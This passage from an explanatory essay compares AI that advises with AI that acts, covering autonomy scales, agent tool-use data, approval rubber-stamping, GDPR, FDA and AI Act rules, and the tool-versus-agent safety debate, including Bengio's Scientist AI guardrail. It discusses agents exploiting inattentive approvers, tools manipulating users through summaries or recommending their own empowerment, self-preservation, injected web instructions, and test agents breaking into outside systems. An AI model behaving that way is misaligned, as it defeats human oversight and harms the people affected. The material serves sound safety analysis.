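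The revised model covers sensing and action but, like the original, does not measure whether a system pursues goals. An automatic out-of-office reply detects a new email, selects the stored message and sends it without approval. It would score near the top on every stage it performs, but it follows a fixed routine and would keep sending the message even if its owner came back early.

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale from 1990 that does grade goals. A level 1 system achieves the objectives somebody sets for it, a level 2 system can adapt to changes in its environment, and a level 3 system develops its own objectives. The paper defines "fully autonomous" as level 3 without responsible human oversight. An agent that never asks permission could be at level 10 of the 1978 ladder but only level 2 of the 1990 scale.

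Another objection to the single scale is that more automation does not have to mean less human control. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) reports the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's view that the scale is oversimplified and potentially dangerous because it assumes this trade-off. He rates automation and human control separately. A phone camera, for instance, can set the focus and exposure automatically and still let the photographer change them.

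*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its scale on the user's role. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. The paper illustrates the levels with an agent that has the same model, tools and request at each one. The user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy.

| Level | User's role | How the research gets done |
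|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user does the research, and the agent suggests search terms or completes code |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks which topics to pursue; the user can request changes but not take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a consequential step confirmed |
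| 5 | Observer | The agent writes the report alone, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

Since only the agent's design changes from row to row, Feng and colleagues conclude that developers choose how autonomous an agent is, and that a very capable agent can have a low level of autonomy. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which rates the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts their five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

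Feng and colleagues want independent bodies to certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. To find an agent's level, a tester would first run it without a user, then let the user give approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent reached a set success rate. An agent may need its user in this test because its developers made it ask or because it isn't good enough to finish alone, and the procedure doesn't separate these reasons as their theory does. An agent that only lacked ability could therefore move up a level when its developers installed a better model. Feng and colleagues would partly address this by requiring a new certificate after such a change.

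### One email assistant, four settings

Suppose a supplier writes to ask whether it can deliver on Friday instead of Thursday, and the user's assistant can read the inbox and calendar. The table grades the decision about how to reply.

| Setting | Sensing | Goals | Action | 1978 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises | Reads the inbox | In part: fits the summary to the request | None | 1 |
| Drafts | Reads the inbox and calendar | Yes: writes a reply meant to settle the delivery | None: the user sends the reply | 4 |
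| Sends after approval | The same | The same | Has the means but not the authority | 5 |
| Sends alone | The same | The same | Has the means and the authority | 7 or above |

The main difference between summarising and drafting is the assistant's goal. A summary only has to be accurate, while a draft has to get the delivery arranged. If the supplier replies that Friday is no longer possible, the assistant can read the reply and draft a different message. The summariser's level on the 1978 ladder is misleadingly low because the ladder doesn't count help with information. The 2000 revision would place the summariser high on analysis.

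An AI assistant needs a tool it can call to send emails after a person approves them. Letting it send emails without approval may take only a changed setting, with the same model, prompt and tools. In this example, removing the person is therefore the smallest technical step.

Sensing hardly changes across the four settings, though it would be missing if the user had to paste each email into a chatbot. It matters more when the assistant sends replies on its own. If the supplier withdraws the request a minute later, a user about to press "send" may notice the new email, but an assistant acting alone has to check the inbox again before it replies.

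On Feng and colleagues' scale, a user who approves every email is closer to an "operator" than to a level 4 "approver", because an agent that must ask before each action has little autonomy. An approver's assistant would answer routine emails alone and ask only about certain ones, such as those that promise money. If it answered everything and the user could only watch or switch it off, the user would be an "observer".

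### What can today's agents do?

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives some evidence about which actions developers make available to agents. It covers 177,436 callable tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to other software. A developer publishes a program called an MCP server, which offers one or more tools.

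Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, sorted the tools by what they do directly. Perception tools read data, such as the results of a web search. Reasoning tools, such as calculators and memory stores, help with analysis or planning. Action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or transferring cryptocurrency. The share of use that involved action tools rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

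To get these figures, Stein searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 possible servers, of which 19,388 remained after checks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, classified their tools. Fourteen people with degrees in machine learning then labelled 100 tools each and agreed with the model 81% of the time. That leaves many errors in individual labels, but these alone are unlikely to explain a rise of 38 percentage points unless the model began to make different mistakes in later months.

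The measure of use is a bigger problem. Stein had no records of agents calling tools, so the study counts downloads, which were available for only 3,854 of the servers. It also counts each download as one use of every tool on the server. Suppose a server for controlling a web browser has six tools that click, type or submit and four that read the page. If 100 people download it just to read pages, the study records 600 uses of action tools and 400 of perception tools.

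This matters because browser and computer control drove much of the increase. Among published tools, 36% were action tools and 51% were perception tools, so the high share of action tools in use comes from a minority of popular servers. The figures show that developers are increasingly installing software that can act, but they don't establish that action makes up two-thirds of what agents do.

The sample also leaves out private tools, which many companies build for their own agents, and the ready-made connections that people add to chatbots without downloading anything. Software and other IT tools account for about 90% of the downloads, and Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. Perception tools almost certainly grew in absolute terms even as their share fell, because downloads of the servers rose from about 80,000 to 14 million between January 2025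 and February 2026.

Most action tools support work of medium importance, such as administering computer systems. In occupations where mistakes are serious, the tools usually handle the less serious parts. Medical tools, for example, can process images but not authorise prescriptions, so that decision stays with the physician, roughly as it did with MYCIN. Finance is the main exception. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

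Stein distinguishes an agent's action space, which depends on the tools it can call, from its autonomy, which depends on its configuration. The coding agent Claude Code can ask before it runs a command or carry out many steps from one prompt, depending on its settings. So an assistant that waits for approval can have the same email tool as one that doesn't. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision. The rise in action tools shows that agents have more means to act, but it doesn't measure their authority.

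It can be hard to tell from a list of an AI system's tools what actions it can take. ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, but also through a browser or by running code, if it has the necessary login details. Taking away an agent's email tool does not stop it from sending email if its browser is still logged in to the user's account.

### How closely do people supervise agents?

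Stein cites a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had agents in use. It found that 68% typically let an agent take no more than ten steps before a person intervenes. The number of steps is a poor guide to what an agent can do, since an agent can pay an invoice in three steps or read a hundred files without changing anything. The limit is therefore only weak evidence of close supervision.

Programmers seem to give their agents more freedom as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, examined how people use Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let the agent take all its actions without asking in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for several hundred sessions.

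The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does after one message from the user. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how users supervise the agent, from approving each action beforehand to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That account is plausible, and working this way may be sensible for code, because a programmer can usually undo a bad edit. However, experienced users could also be interrupting more because they give the agent harder work, on which it makes more mistakes. People who stay with a tool for hundreds of sessions probably trusted it more to begin with, so the difference between the groups may not show how individuals change. Interrupting also protects only users who are watching, and it is too late once the agent has done something they cannot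 undo.

### When does approval become a formality?

An approval is a formality if the person would have approved a bad proposal too. A high approval rate does not prove that approvals are formalities. Suppose a system makes 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are wrong. A careful reviewer rejects 15 of the wrong ones and 5 correct ones, and so approves 98%. An inattentive reviewer who rejects 20 proposals at random also approves 98%, but on average catches less than one of the 20 mistakes.

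The careful reviewer rejects 75% of the wrong proposals and about 0.5% of the right ones, while the inattentive reviewer rejects 2% of both kinds. An employer could find out which reviewer it has by adding proposals it knows are wrong, with a safeguard to stop them from taking effect, and counting how many the reviewer rejects.

Even experts may accept a computer's suggestion without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* notes that studies of level 4 systems disagree about whether experts show this bias. Some disagreement is to be expected, since an expert with time and a clear explanation can check a suggestion more carefully than one with a queue of cases.

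Feng and colleagues leave open how to avoid what they call "meaningless rubber stamping". They also worry that an agent with goals contrary to its user's could exploit the user's inattention to get risky actions approved. They argue that if a simple approval is all that separates a level 4 agent from a harmful result, its risks are similar to those of a level 5 agent, which needs no approval.

One remedy is for the agent to ask for approval less often, so that people still pay attention when it does. The agent then has to recognise which actions are consequential, which Feng and colleagues expect to be difficult. The spread of general-purpose tools makes this harder. A developer can require approval for every use of a tool that only transfers cryptocurrency. But an agent with a browser may download a file it needs or malware, as Stein points out, and a rule based on the tool's name treats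 both alike. The user must then review many harmless actions or let some dangerous ones through.

### SCHUFA: when a score counts as a decision

Courts have had to deal with people who almost always follow a recommendation. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent.

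The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and the company gave only a general description. SCHUFA maintained that it supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that when the German credit agency SCHUFA calculates a person's credit score, the calculation is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low enough score led to refusal almost every time. The judges were concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to give the explanation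 required for automated decisions and the bank generally could not give it.

Under the ruling, whether a score counts as a decision depends on what the recipient does with it. The same score could therefore be a decision at one bank and only information at another, and the company that calculates it may not know how each bank uses it. The Court gave no figure for how strongly a bank must rely on a score before it counts as a decision.

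The refusal rate, like an approval rate, can't show whether the bank's staff were paying attention, because a conscientious loan officer may agree with an accurate score nearly every time. A better test would be whether the officer would have lent to the same person if the score had been higher, but a rejected applicant could hardly prove that. The Court's test is cruder but easier to apply, and its mistakes tend to favour the applicant. The ruling interprets the present wording of Article 22, which the European Commission proposed to revise in November 2025.

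### The FDA: can the clinician check the reasoning?

American law emphasises whether the person can disagree with the software. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions from the rules for medical devices. To qualify, the software must support a health professional and must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained how it applies these conditions in guidance issued in 2022 and revised in January 2026.

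Two features of MYCIN favor exemption: it had no access to images or signals, and a physician could type WHY to see the rule behind a question. But the FDA's 2022 guidance did not extend the exemption to software that gives a single specific recommendation. The 2026 version is more lenient if only one option is clinically appropriate, but this might not help MYCIN, since specialists often prefer different antibiotics for the same patient. Meningitis is also an emergency, and the FDA has treated software for urgent decisions as a device because the clinician may not have time to review the reasoning. A modern MYCIN could therefore need FDA clearance even though it only advises physicians.

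A language model can print reasons and cite guidelines, but these may not be what produced its answer. A clinician can still check whether the guidelines support the advice, and that may be enough for the decision at hand. It is less clear that this counts as reviewing the basis for the recommendation.

The FDA's test has a practical advantage over the Court's because a developer can design for it before anyone uses the product. The FDA test's weakness is that clinicians who can review the reasoning may not do so.

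### The EU AI Act: advice is included from the start

The EU's AI Act draws no line between advising and acting in its basic definition of an AI system. It defines one as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" that can influence physical or virtual environments. The definition, which has applied since February 2025, covers systems with varying levels of autonomy, so leaving the last step to a person does not take a system outside the Act.

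The distinction between advising and acting also affects how the Act classifies systems by risk. A system in a sensitive field such as recruitment normally counts as high-risk unless it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task. This exception never applies to a system that profiles people, that is, automatically evaluates their personal characteristics. The Act's human oversight rules require providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when a system supplies recommendations for a person to decide on.

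These laws depend little on a system's level on the ladder. The recruiter's system that reduces 200 applications to five is only at level 3. If it evaluates the candidates automatically, it is high-risk under the AI Act, and if nobody reads the other 195 applications, each rejection is probably an automated decision under the GDPR. The email assistant that accepts a Friday delivery by itself is at level 7 or above, but neither the GDPR's restriction nor the AI Act's high-risk rules would normally apply to it, because the choice of delivery day has minor consequences.

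## Would AI that only advises be safer than AI that acts?

The main argument for building powerful AI as an advisor is that a person reviewing its advice can reject a harmful proposal before anything happens. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this argument in 2012 while criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI. In a passage that a forum reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he complained that the institute had neglected the difference between "tool" and "agent" AI.

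### Karnofsky's proposal

Tool AI and agent AI both start by using a data set D to calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P. An agent then executes A, while a tool shows the user A, its likely intermediate results, and other actions that would also score well on P.

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. A self-driving car could do the same calculation and then drive the route.

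Karnofsky thought a tool would have no reason to deceive anyone, because it is instructed only to work out what would maximise P and report the answer, not to maximise P itself. It might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would not do so to influence the user. He expected tools to be the normal form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, because programmers can separate calculating from executing in almost all existing software.

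That separation also makes a tool easy to turn into an agent. A programmer who can replace "execute A" with "display A" can also reverse the change. Similarly, an email assistant that waits for approval may need only a new setting to send messages without it.

### Can people check the advice?

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky classed tool AI as a kind of planning oracle. He argued that such a system would be hard to design, that it was not obvious that people should or would build AGI this way, and that human review offers little protection when the advice is too complex to check.

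A driver can see that a route leading into a lake is absurd. But if a government asked for a plan to end a recession and received 300 linked measures that each looked reasonable, officials probably could not tell whether the measures would work together. Officials who could judge that would have had less need to ask for the plan.

If reviewers catch a share c of harmful proposals, review reduces the number that get through by a factor of 1/(1 − c). If they catch 90%, a tenth as many get through. If the advice becomes so complex that they catch only 5%, the factor is 1.05, and the system is hardly safer than one that acts without review.

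Some advice is much easier to check than to produce. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that an AI generated in a single batch, many of them formalised in Lean, a language in which a program can verify each step of a proof. A reader need not trust the AI that wrote such a proof, although somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. Other advice, such as a plan to end a recession, is not something a program can verify in this way.

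When users can't work out for themselves where a plan leads, they depend on the tool's summary of it. In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Stuart Armstrong imagines asking a superintelligent tool how to prevent human suffering. Killing everyone would technically achieve this, and so would curing all diseases. If the tool labelled both plans clearly, people would pick the second. But a real plan would consist of steps such as funding a certain laboratory and emailing a certain politician, and people would have to rely on the summary to know where these led.

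The tool therefore needs a rule for what counts as a good summary, and Armstrong argues that this rule is as hard to get right as an agent's goal. If a good summary is one that people will later agree was good, the tool could score well by recommending a plan that changes people's minds. People also can't choose the rule by comparing sample summaries of such plans, because they don't know what the plans would do.

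Armstrong concludes that a tool is slightly safer than an agent, "but not by much". An agent could carry out a plan that begins by killing people one at a time. A tool's users would refuse such a plan or, if its wording hid the killing, become suspicious after the first two deaths and stop. Because the plan would fail, the tool would not propose it. For the same reason, however, the tool would be more likely to propose plans that people won't want to stop until it is too late.

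This conclusion assumes that the tool considers how users will react when it ranks plans. A planning oracle, which recommends the plan that would be best if people followed it, has no such incentive to make its plans appealing. It still has to choose which of a plan's thousands of effects to mention, so a careless summary could omit a disastrous one even if the oracle isn't trying to deceive anyone.

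### Would a tool recommend becoming an agent?

In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Armstrong adds that the best plan a tool could propose may be to turn it into an agent. A good plan uses the owner's resources effectively, and the AI is one of those resources. For almost any goal, a very capable AI would achieve more by pursuing the goal directly than by writing instructions for slower and less capable people.

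For example, suppose a company asks a tool how to cut its electricity bill. The tool could list 40 changes for the staff to make, some of which they would forget, or it could recommend that the company let it control the heating and lights. The second plan would probably save more, so the tool could rank it first without any desire for power. A human consultant might well recommend something similar.

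The argument applies only to a tool that considers plans involving itself. Google Maps never recommends that the driver hand over the steering wheel, because it searches only for routes. A designer could tell a tool to produce one plan and stop, but a commenter under Armstrong's post points out that this limits what the tool does without limiting what the plan can contain. In another reply, a commenter concedes that the argument works in a toy example and that nobody has shown how far it extends to real systems.

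So far, tools have not needed to recommend the change. Developers have made it themselves, for commercial reasons.

### Are agents worth more?

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose to agents because agents are more economically useful and become more intelligent.

The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. Suppose an AI takes nine minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes one minute to approve it. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the total falls from 10 minutes to 1.9, and the person accounts for 53% of it. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, the total falls to 1.09 minutes, and the person accounts for 92%. As long as a person has to approve each decision, no improvement to the AI can make the whole process more than ten times faster.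 The AI's owner therefore gains more from removing the person as the AI improves.

People can also stop adding anything to an AI's advice. Gwern describes how this happened in "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs. Grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players won by choosing well among the moves the programs suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, sometimes mistakes as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Players still contributed mainly by preparing openings beforehand.

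Chess suits this argument because the program has all the relevant information about the position. When an assistant lacks relevant information, such as a promise its user made to a neighbour, the person may still improve the result even if the AI reasons better.

Speed also makes failures harder to stop. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software lost money faster than its staff could work out what was wrong. High-frequency trading is too fast to keep many people in the loop, so few people are ready to intervene when a program fails.

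Language models have followed much of the path Gwern predicted. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it could only exchange text with its user, which made it an advisor. During 2023 OpenAI gave it tools, including web browsing and the ability to run code. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* (2023), an online forum discussion, one contributor credited Karnofsky with roughly foreseeing the boom in generative AI but thought Gwern was winning, because people were turning the models into agents as fast as they could. Coding agents are now common, and developers download far more tools that let agents act than they used to.

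The economic prediction was therefore right about the direction but less accurate about what users want. Gwern claims that people want results and see advice as a poor substitute, but players in Zhu and colleagues' bargaining game tended to prefer the advisor to the delegate, even though the delegate seemed to earn them more. Many products also still ask for approval before consequential actions. Gwern does acknowledge that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the change.

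### Are agents more intelligent?

Gwern's second argument is that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can choose to behave like a tool whenever acting would not help. This resembles the guarantee that the best closed-loop policy is at least as good as the best open-loop one, and it shares the weakness of covering only the best case. As Gwern acknowledges, a real agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and enough time to benefit from its exploration.

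A system can learn faster if it chooses its own actions. Suppose a material's melting point could be any of 1,024 temperatures, one degree apart, and each test shows whether the material has melted at a given temperature. A system that uses earlier results to choose each test can halve the range every time and find the answer in 10 tests. If the tests were all fixed in advance, it would need 1,023 to be certain of the answer.

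Gwern applies this idea at several levels. A model can choose which parts of its input to focus on, how long to compute, which examples to train on and which experiments to run. It can also help design its successor. An AI that makes these choices well should learn more from the same resources than one that accepts whatever data and computation it receives.

Most of these choices do not require an agent in the sense used here. A chatbot that concentrates on the relevant part of a question, or reasons longer about a hard one, changes nothing outside itself. An advisor could also find the melting point in 10 tests by asking a laboratory technician to run each one. The advisor would be slower, so the argument about intelligence depends partly on the argument about speed.

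Language models are evidence against the strongest version of Gwern's claim, because they became broadly capable mainly by predicting text that people had already written, without choosing the text or running experiments. But the supply of good human text is limited. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past this limit by training AI on data from its own interactions, in simulations and in the real world. If so, the most capable future advisors may be systems that spent much of their training as agents.

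Developers could still release such a system as an advisor. Taking away its tools would remove its means of acting, but any goals it had acquired in training would remain. Armstrong warned in 2012 that a superintelligent AI might need goals at some point in its development, and that somebody would then have to make sure those goals were gone.

### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues want to prevent such goals from forming. Like Kenton and colleagues, they worry in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) that agents may seek resources and try to preserve themselves, whatever their goals. They propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without trying to change it. One part generates theories to account for the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions, with explicit estimates of uncertainty.

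They hope scientists will use it for research, including research on how to build more advanced AI safely. It could also serve as a guardrail for agents by estimating how likely a proposed action is to do harm and blocking it if the risk is too high.

The most detailed account is in Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. At the centre of the design is a Predictor, Q, which receives a context x and a statement y and returns the probability that y is true. Its target is

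Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

where P₀ is a broad set of starting probabilities and Dₙ is a fixed collection of n observations. If the evidence gives a drug a 30% chance of causing liver damage, the right answer is 30%, even if an answer of 5% would get the drug approved and save lives.

Before training, separate software labels the data. It records direct measurements and proven theorems as facts, but it records most text only as something somebody said. For example, it would record that the Flat Earth Society claimed the Earth is accelerating upwards, and the Predictor would estimate separately whether the claim is true. A sentence such as "I don't want to be switched off" would likewise be evidence about its author. An ordinary language model learns to continue such sentences and may pick up the attitudes they express.

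The training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that developers may not reward, rank or select a Predictor based on what happens when people use its answers. For example, they may not choose between two saved versions based on which did better after release. They can record what happened as data for a later Predictor, but only as facts for it to explain.

This rule is hard for a company to follow. Developers normally keep the version of a product that customers like best, and doing so here would be a form of selection by consequences.

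A separate program, the scaffold, makes any decision to act, using criteria that people can read and audit. In the earlier bank example, where a forecast of either 10% or 90% would come true, the Predictor would not favor either one, and the scaffold could select 10% under a written rule to use the less harmful forecast.

Karnofsky's tool and the Scientist AI therefore leave out different properties of an agent. Karnofsky's tool doesn't act, so a person has to carry out its plan. Bengio and colleagues try to remove the goal from the part of the Scientist AI that makes predictions, but they allow software to act on those predictions.

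### What have Bengio and colleagues proved?

The 2026 paper proves that the target Pₙ is itself consequence-invariant in a precise sense. Let σ (sigma) be any way of relabelling possible futures that leaves the past and all the starting probabilities unchanged. A predictor is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every such σ. In other words, it treats futures alike if they differ only in their labels.

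In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the forecast influences which way it goes. The situation is symmetrical around zero. A consequence-invariant predictor can't drive the number to +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull just as strongly towards −5 on the other side of zero. But it could drive the number to zero, which is its own mirror image. Consequence invariance therefore rules out some kinds of steering but permits others, as the paper acknowledges.

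A real Predictor will only approximate Pₙ, so the main theorem concerns imperfect Predictors. The theorem assumes a guardrail that withholds any answer predicted to raise the risk of a specified harm by too much. The guardrail measures risk in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. On this scale, doubling any small risk adds about 0.7, whether the rise is from 1% to 2% or from one in 100,000 to two in 100,000.

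A Predictor counts as dangerous if releasing all the answers that pass its guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a set limit. The theorem states that at any step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Predictors can be grouped into bands with roughly equal training error. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. C is the most that training can multiply this share within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

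The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C × R by definition, so the average over all the bands can't exceed C × R either. The theorem is correct but gives no reason to believe that C and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues accept that nobody can calculate either directly. Testers could show that R is large by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not show that R is small.

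They argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users before the harm occurred. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues offer this number only as an illustration, and it depends almost entirely on the assumption that errors are independent. If instead one Predictor in a million has a single flaw that produces all 10,000 errors, such as underrating any harm that builds up slowly, then the dangerous share is at least one in a million, however many errors the harm requires. Bengio and colleagues recognise that their estimate can fail if harmful errors coincide with common ways for Predictors to differ.

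The paper's case for a small C is more convincing. Training that never uses the consequences of the answers gives no direct reward for causing harm, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. Training a model on people's approval, by contrast, directly rewards answers for their effect on the reader. Experiments would be needed to show how often such accidents would happen, and the paper reports none.

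The argument also requires the ideal target Pₙ to be safe behind its guardrail. If the data contain no sign of a danger, even a perfectly honest Predictor will miss it. Small risks can also add up. If 100 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.05, and the effects add, the total rise is 5, which multiplies the odds by almost 150.

The theorem does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or interactions between several Predictors. The paper sets out requirements for the software that labels the data but does not provide a finished algorithm. It makes a serious case that a goal-free predictor is possible, though most of the work of building one remains.

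### What if the Predictor can use tools?

Bengio and colleagues let the Predictor use the results of tool calls, but each call must help answer the current question more accurately, and its result may enter the Predictor only as information. The labelling software must first process any new document, so that an instruction hidden in a web page becomes a record of what somebody wrote. If a trained component chooses which tools to call, it must be judged by the accuracy of the predictions, not by any effect on the world.

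These conditions suit a search engine or a calculator but are harder to apply to tools that both inform and act. Running a program may show whether it works, but the program may also delete a file. Ordering a laboratory experiment would improve a prediction about a drug but also use up money and materials. A rule about the purpose of a tool call doesn't limit its side effects, so the scaffold would need separate rules for those.

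The paper leaves the design of a full agent with tools to future work. It warns that the theory would no longer apply if the Predictor were trained on its own interactions, with feedback on the results, because that would bring back selection by consequences. Genewein and colleagues expect similar training to overcome the shortage of data. If they are right, keeping the Scientist AI's guarantee may mean accepting a less capable system.

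The scaffold can also consult an ordinary, untrusted agent and use the Predictor as a guardrail. The whole system would then be an agent, and its safety would depend on how well the Predictor judged each action. Blocking an action can also cause harm. An insulin pump that stops whenever it is uncertain can injure its user, yet the theory assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice.

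### What harm can each do?

An advisor can do harm only by influencing what people believe and do. An agent can influence people too, since it can also write to them, and it can do other kinds of harm directly.

| Property | How an advisor can do harm | What an agent adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Gives bad advice because the user left something out | Reads false or hostile material and acts on it before anyone sees it |
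| Goals | Slants its advice to bring about a result | Tries other routes when something blocks the first |
| Action | Persuades someone to do harm, or helps someone who already wants to | Deletes, pays or sends something that nobody can take back |

The difference in safety is greatest when the action is fast and irreversible. If an advisor wrongly recommends deleting a database, its user has a chance to remember that there is no backup, whereas an agent may already have deleted it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported that agents they were testing had gone beyond their authorised scope and broken into the systems of outside organisations. An advisor with the same faulty judgement could have caused these break-ins only if somebody had carried out its instructions.

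The difference in safety between advising and acting is smallest when the user wants to do harm. Someone who asks for help with a cyberattack will not reject good advice on how to carry it out, so the usual safeguard of a person who can refuse is missing. An advisor can also mislead many people in the same way. If a million people consult one chatbot about their medicines, an error can reach thousands before anyone notices the pattern. Each person can refuse the advice, but they may all know too little to see the error.

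Persuasion falls between these cases. A persuasive advisor can get people to give it some of an agent's powers. Armstrong pointed out that these include the power to act.

### Is it enough to withhold the power to act?

Karnofsky's position is most convincing where the work is slow anyway. If an AI proposes a new drug and the clinical trial takes two years, a week of human review adds about 1% to the time. By Amdahl's law, removing the reviewer would barely speed up the whole process, so the developer has almost no reason to do it. Much of the hoped-for benefit of AI in science and medicine would come from similarly slow work, and an advisor could provide it. The position is less convincing for emergency braking, where a second of review could kill someone.

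The competitive pressure that Gwern describes is a stronger objection to advice-only AI in markets where speed decides who wins. A trading firm that has a person approve each trade loses business to one that doesn't, while other people may bear much of the loss if the faster system fails. A firm can't solve this alone, but a law that applied to every firm could. Such a law would have to deal with reviewers who approve everything and with companies that could convert an advisor into an agent in an afternoon.

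The remaining position is that the danger lies in an AI's goals more than in its means of acting. An automatic brake acts without permission and can kill someone if it fails, but nobody expects it to resist being switched off. A contributor to *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, suggests that even Google Maps has the goal of making the pixels on the screen show the shortest route. It is harmless because it has no other goals.

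A system can acquire a broader goal without gaining new ways to act. Gwern notes that YouTube once used a program that predicted the next video a person would watch, then replaced it with one trained by reinforcement learning. Both programs only displayed suggestions, but the newer one learned to choose them based on the rewards they brought. Limiting it to advice would have changed nothing, because it could already do no more than make suggestions.

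Nobody can yet reliably verify a capable model's goals, but an engineer can check whether it has the password to a bank account. Withholding the password limits the damage if the goals turn out to be bad. Removing the goals from the Predictor does not determine what the complete system will do, because whoever writes the scaffold can give that system any goal.
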